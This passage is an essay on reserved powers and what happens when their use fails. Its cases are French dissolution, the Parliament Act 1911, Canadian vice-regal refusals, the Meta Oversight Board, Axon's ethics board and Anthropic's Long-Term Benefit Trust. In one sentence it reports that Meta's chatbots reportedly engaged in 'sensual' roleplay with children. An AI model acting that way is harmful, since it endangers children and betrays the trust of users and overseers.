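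Denis Baranger stresses that Macron had full discretion to dissolve the Assembly, apart from a duty to consult (*Ce que la dissolution nous apprend de la Ve République*, La Grande Conversation, 2025). He thinks the dissolution set off a crisis of the regime, so a power can survive a failed use and still do damage. The contrast between 1877 and 1997 suggests that losing an election isn't enough to destroy a right of dissolution. The power was lost for so long after 1877 because the president also needed the cooperation of the people who had beaten him.

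This case fits the strongest of the three meanings of "permanent", which is that nobody fears any later holder of the power. The legal right survived, and the republicans kept it when they revised the constitution in 1884. UNJF, a French provider of online law courses, therefore classes its disuse as an informal revision. The lack of fear outlasted the constitution by some years, until new rules and a directly elected president ended it.

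Constitutional historians dispute how much else the presidency lost. Stéphane Rials argued that the crisis barred presidents from using most of their legal powers but left them considerable influence, depending on their personality and allies. The effect on the Chamber is also hard to measure. France had 104 governments between 1875 and 1940, and Lemaire thinks deputies probably found it easier to dominate these governments without the threat of dissolution. But the parties were also too loosely organised to sustain a stable majority, and deputies might have behaved much the same way even if they had feared an early election.

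### Britain: the rejected budget of 1909

Until 1911 the House of Lords could reject any bill. Its large Conservative majority had blocked several bills of the Liberal government elected in 1906, including ones on voting and pub licensing, without losing the veto. By long convention, however, the Lords left taxation to the elected House of Commons. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for pensions and warships. The Commons passed his budget by 379 votes to 149. On 30 November the Lords rejected it by 350 to 75, saying they would not consent "until it has been submitted to the judgment of the country".

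The voters' verdict was less clear than the eventual outcome suggests. In the election of January 1910 the Liberals lost more than 100 seats and finished with 274, against 272 for the Conservatives and their allies. The Liberals now needed the support of Labour and of 71 Irish Nationalists. The Irish members disliked the budget, which raised the duty on whiskey, but they wanted to abolish the Lords' veto because the Lords had used it in 1893 to stop self-government for Ireland. The Lords let the budget through in April 1910, as they had promised to do if voters supported it. This was no longer enough to protect the veto, because the Lords' failed use of it had given the Irish Nationalists, whose grievance was much older than the budget dispute, the chance to attack it.

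The government's Parliament Bill would replace the Lords' veto with a power to delay legislation, but the Lords could veto the bill itself. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, therefore turned to another reserved power, the monarch's right to create new peers. In November 1910 King George V secretly agreed to create enough Liberal peers to pass the bill if the government won another election. The December election gave almost the same result as January's, and in July 1911 Asquith told the Conservative leaders about the promise.

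Some peers thought Asquith was bluffing until a minister read out the king's commitment in the House on 10 August. The Lords then accepted the bill by 131 votes to 114. Most Conservatives abstained, but 37 voted with the government, which would have lost without them. The Conservatives had good reason to give in, because if the king had created several hundred Liberal peers, the bill would have passed anyway and the new majority would not have wanted to delay later Liberal bills. Accepting the bill weakened the Lords but kept the house under Conservative control.

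| Type of bill | Before 1911 | Parliament Act 1911 | Since 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money bills | Absolute veto | Delay of one month | Delay of one month |
| Most other public bills | Absolute veto | The Commons must pass the bill in three successive sessions over at least two years | The Commons must pass it in two successive sessions over at least one year |
| Bills to extend the life of a parliament | Absolute veto | Absolute veto | Absolute veto |

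The act also cut the maximum length of a parliament from seven years to five. This made the Lords' power to delay bills more valuable, because a bill they hold up late in a parliament may have to survive an election before it can become law.

### What the Lords could do with a delay

The first major use of the new delaying power nearly amounted to a veto. The government introduced a bill for Irish Home Rule in 1912, and the Lords rejected it twice in 1913. During the delay, opponents in Ulster organised and armed a militia. The bill became law without the Lords' consent in September 1914, but the First World War had begun, and Parliament suspended the act for the duration of the war. It never took effect. A two-year delay would have been a minor inconvenience in a quieter period, so the strength of a delaying power depends heavily on what happens during the delay.

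Between 1914 and 2004, governments used the procedure to pass only seven acts over the Lords' objections. They included a 1991 act to prosecute war crimes from the Nazi period and the 2004 ban on hunting with dogs. The Lords had more influence than this small number suggests, because a government that wants a bill passed the same year will often make concessions to win their consent. In 1949 the government agreed to put off nationalising the steel industry until after the next election. In October 2008 the Lords voted by 309 to 118 against letting the police hold terrorism suspects for 42 days without charge, and the government dropped the plan instead of spending a year forcing it through.

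After losing a confrontation over a broader use of their powers, the Lords also limited when they would use the delay. From 1945 the Conservative majority accepted that it should not reject bills promised in a winning party's manifesto, which became known as the Salisbury convention. This made a clash with a newly elected government less likely and left the power for cases where ministers had weaker public backing.

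An override clause that can be used to amend itself gives the holder of the remaining power very little security, and the 1911 compromise had this weakness. In 1947 the Labour government, worried about its steel bill, proposed to shorten the Lords' delay from two years to one. The Lords refused, and in 1949 the Commons used the 1911 procedure to pass the change without them. Lawyers argued for decades over whether a government could use the 1911 act to widen its own powers under it. Opponents of the hunting ban took the question to court, and in 2005 nine law lords unanimously upheld the 1949 act.

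In Britain, the Parliament Act 1911 removed the House of Lords' legal right to veto ordinary bills, and nobody has restored it in more than a century. The Lords' rejection of the 1909 budget contributed to this loss, but it also took a Commons majority that depended on Irish votes and a king who was willing to create peers.

Historians disagree about whether Lloyd George set a trap. He mocked the peers in public while they were considering the budget, and some historians think he wanted them to reject it so he could fight an election against them. Others point out that the government badly needed the revenue, and that putting reforms into a budget looked like a way around the veto because the Lords were expected to let a budget pass. The second account seems more plausible, since an election was a large risk for a government that went on to lose its majority, and it would mean that each side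 misjudged the other.

### Powers that lapse through disuse

A power can lapse through disuse without any lost confrontation, as the British monarch's right to refuse assent to a bill did after Queen Anne last used it in 1708.

Long disuse doesn't always have this effect, though. By 1911, no monarch had created a group of peers to change a majority in the Lords since 1712, when Anne appointed twelve. Yet the threat of doing so got an electoral reform bill through the Lords in 1832, and it worked on the 37 Conservatives in 1911. The difference is in who would support using the power. Creating peers would have helped an elected government pass its bill, while refusing assent would set the monarch against that government. When some Conservatives urged George V to refuse assent to Irish Home Rule, he considered it and then signed the bill. A challenger should therefore consider who would support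 the holder of an old power today, as well as when it was last used.

### Canada: Byng's refusal in 1926

Canada's governor general represents the monarch and normally follows the prime minister's advice, including advice to dissolve Parliament for an election. In October 1925 the Liberals under William Lyon Mackenzie King won 100 of the 245 seats in the House of Commons, and the Conservatives under Arthur Meighen won 115. King stayed in office with the support of the Progressives, a farmers' party. In June 1926 a corruption scandal in the customs department turned enough Progressives against him that he expected to lose a vote of censure, so he asked for an election before the vote.

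The governor general, Lord Byng, refused because he thought Meighen should have a chance to govern first. King resigned on 28 June. Meighen took office the next day, but a member who accepted a paid ministerial post then had to give up his seat and stand for election again. Meighen therefore lost his vote in the House, and he gave his colleagues only acting posts so that they could keep their seats. King attacked this arrangement as unlawful. In the early hours of 2 July, the government lost by 96 votes to 95. A Progressive who had promised not to vote, to balance an absent Conservative, voted by mistake.

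Byng then granted Meighen the election he had refused King. King campaigned against the refusal as interference by a British official in Canadian self-government. In September the Liberals won 116 seats to the Conservatives' 91, and the support of allied members gave King a working majority. Byng's refusal was legally effective, but within three months it had led to the election he wanted to avoid and to King's return as prime minister.

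Voters probably did not reject Byng's judgement as clearly as this result implies. The Conservatives won more votes than the Liberals, 45.4% to 42.9%, and their share fell by less than one percentage point from 1925. The Liberals gained seats partly because they and the Progressives avoided running against each other in many places. Later politicians nevertheless tended to remember the result as a lesson about governors general, and that memory may have mattered more for deterrence than what voters thought.

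King used his victory to change the office. At a conference in London that autumn, Britain and its self-governing dominions agreed that they were equal in status, and that a governor general represented the monarch, not the British government. This removed King's main argument against Byng. A later governor general who refused an election could no longer be accused of acting for London, so the reform may have made the power easier to defend.

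Constitutional scholars still disagree about whether Byng was right. In a 1943 book, Eugene Forsey defended him, arguing that the last election was recent, another government was possible and King was trying to escape a censure vote. Critics reply that a governor general should refuse only when the alternative government can survive, and that Meighen's fell in days. Forsey's case is stronger if one judges Byng by what he knew on 28 June, since a single mistaken vote decided the outcome. But Meighen's majority was so thin that his government's survival depended on luck, and Byng could have foreseen this.

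No governor general has refused a prime minister an election since. That could mean the power has lapsed, but prime ministers may also avoid asking when they expect a refusal, and in most cases no other party leader could have formed a government. In 1979 Governor General Edward Schreyer made Prime Minister Joe Clark wait while he considered whether anyone else could govern, so he evidently thought he could refuse, though he then granted the election.

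### British Columbia: a refusal that held

Canada's provinces have lieutenant governors with similar powers. In May 2017 the British Columbia Liberals won 43 of the province's 87 seats, the New Democratic Party (NDP) 41 and the Greens three, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *2017 First Minority Government Since 1952*. The NDP and Greens agreed to work together under the NDP's leader, John Horgan. On 29 June they defeated the Liberal premier, Christy Clark, in a confidence vote, and she asked Lieutenant Governor Judith Guichon for another election. Guichon refused and invited Horgan to form a government.

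| | Canada, 1926 | British Columbia, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last election | Eight months | Seven weeks |
| Position of the government | Expecting to lose a censure vote | Had lost a confidence vote, 44 to 42 |
| Support for the alternative | No firm agreement with the Progressives | Written agreement covering 44 of 87 members |
| What the alternative achieved | Fell within days | Governed for more than three years |
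| Response of the refused leader | Campaigned against the refusal and won | Resigned that evening |

Clark had little room to resist, partly because she had publicly accepted Guichon's right to decide a month earlier. She could hardly then call the decision illegitimate. *Some Discretion* (2017), an article on the Canadian constitutional blog Parliamentum, quotes Clark's statement of 30 May that the choice of who should govern was "solely hers", meaning Guichon's, and that Clark would not ask for an election. Guichon also took care over how she made the decision. Michael Prince, a professor at the University of Victoria, said in the Times Colonist's *Lieutenant-governor invites Horgan to take over, rejects another election* (2017) that Guichon had let Clark make her case, and that the gap before Guichon met Horgan helped to establish her independence.

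The refusal could still have ended as Byng's did. Providing a Speaker from its own side would have cost Horgan's alliance its one-seat majority. Parliamentum's *Clark’s Resignation, Horgan’s Appointment, and Responsible Government In British Columbia* (2017) warned that one absent member could then bring down his government, and predicted that Clark would copy Mackenzie King by demanding her job back so that she could call an election. Instead, Clark soon left politics, and that September a Liberal member agreed to serve as Speaker, which gave the alliance a slightly larger margin. Horgan himself called an early election in 2020 and won a majority.

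In Canada, the legal right survived the failure, and so did some belief in it. Any damage that Byng's defeat did to his own authority ended when he left Canada in October 1926, a few weeks after the election. The strongest meaning of "permanent" fits France but not the evidence from British Columbia. The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Lieutenant Governor* lists Byng's refusal and Guichon's as the two leading examples of a representative of the Crown declining a first minister's advice, so a use that failed politically has become a precedent for the power.

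Guichon's success is only a partial disproof, because she faced much weaker resistance than Byng did. Clark had already lost the legislature's confidence and gave up within hours, while King fought a national election over the issue. Guichon also held a provincial office, so a federal prime minister might still expect a governor general to hesitate. Her case does show that a successor can use a discredited power when a workable alternative government is ready before the refusal. MacMahon never had one, and Byng had one for only three days.

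## Oversight councils at Meta and Axon

MacMahon, the House of Lords and Byng held powers that came from a constitution. A council that oversees a company from within is in a weaker position because the company created and funds it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board the power to bind the company on a narrow range of matters and to advise it on a wider range. The ethics board at Axon, which makes the Taser stun weapon, could only advise.

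### How Meta appoints and pays its board

In 2018, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested a body "almost like a Supreme Court" for disputes over posts, and the Oversight Board took its first cases in 2020. Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs, and together they chose the other founding members. Since then, a committee of the board has picked candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them for up to three terms of three years. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

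Meta appoints the trustees of the Oversight Board's trust and funds it. The board received $130 million through the trust in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. According to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), in 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three more years. Meta can't take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to give more.

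| | Rulings on individual posts | Recommendations on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's obligation | Carry them out promptly, unless that could break the law | Consider them and reply publicly within 60 days |
| Reach | One post, plus identical posts in a parallel context if Meta finds this feasible | Rules for billions of users |
| Number by the end of 2025 | More than 200 | 326 |

The Oversight Board's rulings are called binding, and Dawn reported that Meta has made legal commitments to implement them. But Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, points out that the charter provides no means of enforcing the rulings, and argues that they have force only as long as Meta agrees they do.

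### The ruling on Donald Trump

Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and then asked the Oversight Board whether the decision was right. On 5 May the board agreed that Trump had broken Facebook's rules by praising the rioters, but found that an indefinite suspension also violated those rules. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Columbia Journalism Review relayed a *Vanity Fair* report that people who knew Zuckerberg expected him to let the deadline pass. The company instead set a two-year suspension within a month, and it let Trump return in early 2023.

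Facebook obeyed, but it had little reason not to, since almost any penalty with a time limit would have satisfied the ruling. The case therefore doesn't show whether Facebook would have obeyed an order to restore Trump's accounts immediately or ban him for life. Douek counts the board's avoidance of such decisions among its main failings, because it was supposed to make them. The board said at the time that Facebook had imposed a penalty without any standard and was trying to pass its responsibility to somebody else. That is a reasonable position for a court, and it also spared the board a confrontation in its first year that it might have lost.

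### The refusal to suspend Hun Sen

In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech he streamed on Facebook. Meta left the video up. On 29 June the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended a six-month suspension of his Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta took down the video, but at the end of August it declined to suspend him, saying a suspension would not fit its policies.

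Meta was within its rights on both points, because the charter lets the board give orders about content but only advice about anything else. The order to remove the video was less useful than the recommended suspension would have been, because the video had already been online for more than five months, while a suspension would have limited what Hun Sen could post next.

### New rules in January 2025

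Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in January 2025 and dropped hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users, as described in Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. The Oversight Board had no warning of the changes, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, and its first statement welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking.

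The board was much more critical in April, when it decided 11 cases under the new rules. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* quotes its complaint that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board ordered Meta to remove posts with racist slurs, let it leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, and made 17 recommendations. The four in the transgender case included studying how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people and removing the word "transgenderism" from the rules. Meta said it was "assessing feasibility" of removing the word and wouldn't commit to the other three, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*.

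Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's board by selling the business that the board wanted to restrict. Meta can get around its Oversight Board more easily, because the Oversight Board judges posts largely by Meta's own content policies, and Meta can rewrite those before the next ruling instead of defying it. The Oversight Board has some protection because it also weighs Meta's stated values and human rights norms, but an order to remove a post is harder to justify when the policies plainly permit the post.

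### What the compliance figures measure

Meta says it has implemented every Oversight Board ruling. In its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025), the board agrees that Meta has honoured its rulings and replied to its recommendations.

The figures for recommendations are less clear. According to the five-year report, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives almost the same share, 74% of 317, but that includes recommendations in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. In September 2026, the board's website still showed an older figure, 60% of more than 250. The share that Meta has fully carried out because the board asked is therefore probably well below three quarters.

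One recommendation shows how loose the count can be. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to develop a way to measure its work during elections and to publish the results. Meta reported in June 2025 that it had done so. The five-year report presents this as progress, though it states that the board had not yet seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public metrics for how well its enforcement worked.

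Douek's broader objection is that the board counts changes at Meta without finding out whether they help users. The five-year report partly addresses this. After Meta agreed to allow the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" (which can mean "death to" or "down with" Khamenei), Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same accounts, pages and groups, though events in Iran could explain some of the rise. Faster extra reviews of prominent users' posts are easier to credit to Meta. The board had criticised delays in these reviews, and the time to a final decision fell by 96% for 90% of the tasks in the queue between late 2022 and early 2023.

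### More work and less money in 2026

In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases. In May the co-chair Paolo Carozza announced extra money to keep the board running through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount, but heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* gives it in the headline. If the board receives nothing more for 2028, it will have less than half the $30 million a year that Meta promised in 2024. By July the board had 20 members, although its charter allows up to 40.

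The board's remit has since grown. Under a pilot that began in 2026, it can review Meta's decisions to disable accounts, which would have mattered in a case like Hun Sen's. In its first such review, the board raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026) reports that in September the board ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. In the October statement on elections, the board also criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement and restricting the Brazilian president's advertising accounts. It did so without waiting for a case, which it had rarely done before.

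### Did the refusals weaken the rulings?

Meta kept obeying the Oversight Board's rulings after refusing its recommendation to suspend Hun Sen, and again after rejecting most of its advice on Meta's 2025 rules. Meta promised only to consider the board's advice, so a company that intends to honour every ruling has as much reason to reject unwelcome advice as one that doesn't. A rejected recommendation therefore gives observers little reason to expect Meta to defy a ruling. In the earlier model of a holder that can lose, the multiplier is close to 1.

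Meta has rejected or left undecided about a quarter of the board's 317 recommendations, or roughly 80. If these had been binding too, Meta would have had to accept decisions it didn't want or publicly break its word up to 80 times. After the first few refusals, nobody would have been surprised if it ignored a ruling as well. More likely, though, the board would have asked for less. Keeping recommendations separate from binding rulings therefore probably protected the rulings, and regular compliance on small matters may have become a habit.

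But it protected them partly by keeping them easy for Meta to follow. Each ruling concerns one post among billions, and Carozza told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that such decisions mean much by themselves. He thinks a case matters when the board uses it to press for a wider change, and that pressure relies on the board's advisory function. Meta's perfect compliance with these rulings is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a more burdensome one.

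The arrival of a friendlier administration in Washington explains the board's loss of influence since 2025 better than its earlier defeats do. Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the board's creation, told Platformer that Zuckerberg saw it in 2020 as both right and in his interest, when technology companies feared American regulators. Meta now has less need of an independent body to vouch for it. This change would have weakened the board even if Meta had accepted all its earlier recommendations.

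### Axon's drones and the ethics board

Axon's ethics board had no binding function to protect, but the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data.

In spring 2022 Axon consulted the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial but worked out what safeguards Axon would need if it went ahead. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, although board members had pleaded with it to hold back, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live surveillance cameras. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told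 the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead because the drones could save lives, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported.

Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon said the same day that it was "pausing work on this project". Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned had not. Axon's decision to bypass the board evidently led members who disagreed about the drones to resign together. Wide public criticism of the plan may also have contributed to the pause, but Smith had been defending the plan a few days earlier.

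### A power that works once

The nine advisers could resign only once. By leaving, they also gave up what they called an "unparalleled view" of products Axon was planning, and nobody from the old majority remained to object if the company restarted the project. The resignation achieved its immediate aim, but the nine lost their power by using it, so for later deterrence it was a failed use.

Council members deciding whether to resign have to weigh the present dispute against what they might influence later. In an invented example, resigning raises the chance of stopping a project by 40 percentage points, and stopping it is worth 10 to the members, so resigning gains them 4. If they expect to achieve 6 by staying, they stay, and the company can ignore them this time. If it has ignored them so often that staying is worth only 2, they resign. This suggests that a threat to resign is least believable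 from advisers whom the company usually listens to. A company can therefore keep its council in place by giving way on enough small matters.

A threat to resign also works only if the company wants its advisers to stay. Axon had recruited respected experts, and their departure embarrassed it. The last Ben & Jerry's directors to resign had no leverage of this kind, because Magnum was already pushing directors out. OpenAI's employees won just by threatening to leave, so they kept their jobs and could make the same threat again.

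Axon later set up a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and expanded further into drones. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reported that Axon had bought a military drone maker. In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone company Skydio and become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Neither deal means Axon has revived the Taser drone, and it doesn't appear to have put one on sale. The earlier success on facial recognition did not last. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Better technology and competition might have led Axon to do this even with the original board in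 place, but the members who had objected most strongly were no longer advising it.

### Whether such councils are decorative

Early critics called Meta's board "toothless" and said it had a "Potemkin quality", meaning an impressive front with nothing behind it. Douek rejects this but compares the board to courts under authoritarian rulers, who sometimes allow courts real independence while keeping them away from anything important to the regime. These courts make the regime look lawful and take the blame for awkward decisions. Meta similarly gave its board robust independence within a very small area.

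Klonick thinks money adds to the problem, because members may not want to lose "a very nice paycheck" by pushing Meta too hard. The board's silence in 2025 about reports that Meta's chatbots had engaged in "sensual" roleplay with children supports her view. Its criticism of Meta in October 2026, a few months after the company renewed the board's funding, is evidence against it.

The board's defenders mostly compare it with what came before. Klonick gave it a C but said she would still have created it, because outside groups once needed a personal contact at Facebook to be heard. Douek agrees that it has won reforms campaigners had sought for years and has exposed otherwise opaque systems. The board has changed how Meta notifies users and handles crises, so "decorative" is too strong a word for it. The word better describes the board's power to stop Meta from doing something it badly wants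 to do, since the board had no say over the 2025 rules until they were in force. Axon's advisers had less formal authority but did halt a project that their chief executive had publicly championed, though most of them had to leave to do it.

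## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its untested power

Meta's board and Axon's advisers could object to a decision but could not replace the people who made it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace some of Anthropic's decision-makers, because they choose directors. They have appointed directors since 2024, apparently never against the company's wishes. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public under rules that seem to have reduced the number of board seats the trust can fill alone.

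### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and replaced it with the present one in 2023. The company describes the trust as a body of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's board picked the first five. The trust holds a special kind of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow with time and fundraising, reaching a majority within four years at most.

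Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, describe its other terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee. They may request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They also receive advance notice of certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one such step.

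The trustees can't give orders to anyone at Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or install new ones, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That puts them one step further from the decision than OpenAI's board, which could act directly in 2023. Even the directors' role in a release is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions.

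Enforcement is also lopsided. Morley and his co-authors write that the company can sue to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They mention nobody who could sue on the public's behalf. If the trustees neglected safety for profit, the people best placed to sue them would be those who gained from the neglect. OpenAI's nonprofit at least answers to two attorneys general.

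### Appointments since 2023

Under the original plan, the trust could elect its first director in 2023. Jay Kreps, apparently the first director it chose, joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

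The trust's majority on the board lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force at the time. Trustees who saw their majority as an urgent safeguard would probably have filled the seat faster, although suitable directors are hard to find and the trustees may have known that the rules were about to change.

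Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, remains. One of the other four, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Shah's current colleagues as Stubbs, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

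In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The objection has some force, because trustees without a background in AI safety will rely more on Anthropic's own account of a technical danger. But in a crisis, investors would find Bernanke's judgement harder to dismiss than that of a safety researcher they had never heard of, and the trustees can ask for expert help.

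Nobody appears to have reported that the trust has removed a director or appointed one over the company's objection.

### Who gained what in the share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed that October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Effect on the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
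| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors, but has no other general vote | Can restrain founders and investors, but only through the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | Founders outvote all other stockholders when most of them agree |
| A | The public, and the founders | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Investors can't win a vote that the founders oppose together |
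| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Partners share the profits without a say in elections |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | Staff gain a formal say that OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023 |

The Class F share separates control from ownership almost completely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 847 million shares is about 5% of the company. The seven founders together therefore own roughly 10% of Anthropic. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders, so investors would decide. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas Class T has no expiry date.

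Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which carries no votes. Their lack of votes closes one route by which a partner could pressure the trust, but Microsoft weakened OpenAI's board without any votes. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing power, and the share classes don't affect that relationship.

According to the cover of the prospectus, the trust has authority over a majority of directors, but only "generally". *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors outright and the other stockholders (in practice the founders) elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, a founder, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive,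 Dario Amodei, sits on the committee. Anthropic could put her there because the trust's power over the board exempts the company from Nasdaq's rule that such committees be independent, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

Employees may also have a role. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employee stock that would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. These accounts would fit a rule letting the committee refer a disputed appointment or removal to a staff vote. But Ortutay mentions no such vote, and Popular AI says only that employees vote on specified protections, so the rule's existence and scope remain unconfirmed.

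### What is left of the override clause

The 2023 design included a "failsafe", as Anthropic called it, that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained board seats, on the theory that the company would by then have more experience and more at stake. The trustees could also make changes by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the directors, with the board.

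Anthropic's 2023 announcement, its lawyers' account, and Ortutay's and KSL's descriptions of the prospectus don't give the thresholds for an override. The override clause isn't in the charter. loops found only a way to convert Class T into ordinary stock there, with the trust's consent, and concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still private in early October 2026, as was a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors. loops thought Anthropic might publish both during the offering, but there is no confirmation that it did.

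The trust could evidently still lose its control. KSL reports that the prospectus covers what would happen if the Class T stock ceased to exist or passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

If the old clause survives and counts votes in the ordinary way, the offering has changed who can use it. Outside investors can cast at most 49.9% of the votes, so they can't reach a supermajority without the founders. On top of their special share, the founders would need about a third of the Class A votes if the threshold is two thirds, or about 70% if it is 85%. The clause, which once protected investors from the trust and the founders, would now mostly help the founders against the trust, though only if enough investors voted with them.

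This could change again when the Class F share lapses. Class A holders would then cast all the general votes, and partners' Class N stock generally gains votes when they sell it to an unrelated buyer. KSL reports that, as a defence against a sudden change of control, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. An investor would need at least two annual elections to win a majority of seven seats. The trust will also have fewer rivals by then, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

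### Hollow, tolerable or a different risk

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, argued against the clause in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). He said that outsiders can't tell whether the trust has any power without knowing the thresholds. A few large investors, such as Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to abolish it whenever it became inconvenient. He presented this only as a possibility, and his main demand was that Anthropic publish the terms.

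Morley and his co-authors defend the clause as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees' actions. The trust was new, and its designers might have made mistakes. Investors who can undo a mistake have more reason to put in money at the start, and without money there would be no leading AI company for the trustees to oversee. Morley and his co-authors were Anthropic's lawyers, so one would expect them to defend the clause, but OpenAI's experience supports them on one point. Its investors had no legal means of removing the directors in 2023 and fought them by other means.

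Fried and Reiter accept neither view entirely. In their analysis, Anthropic's override clause reduces the danger of the "double trouble" that they blame on guardians whom nobody can remove, but it creates the opposite danger, that investors will use the clause, or the threat of it, to make the guardians put profit first.

The override clause can weaken the trust even if no one invokes it. In the three-move game, the holder used its power only if the chance of successful resistance was below one half. A trustee who puts the chance of an override at 60% would therefore let a matter pass, and the public would never learn that the clause was the reason. The size of this effect depends on speed as well as on the threshold. Replacing a director could take effect immediately, whereas a vote of thousands of stockholders takes weeks, so a trust that only needed to delay one release might succeed before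 it lost its powers. Stein-Perlman's worry was strongest when a few private investors could have agreed on an override by telephone. Investors are less of a concern now, but much the same worry applies to seven founders who already hold half the votes.

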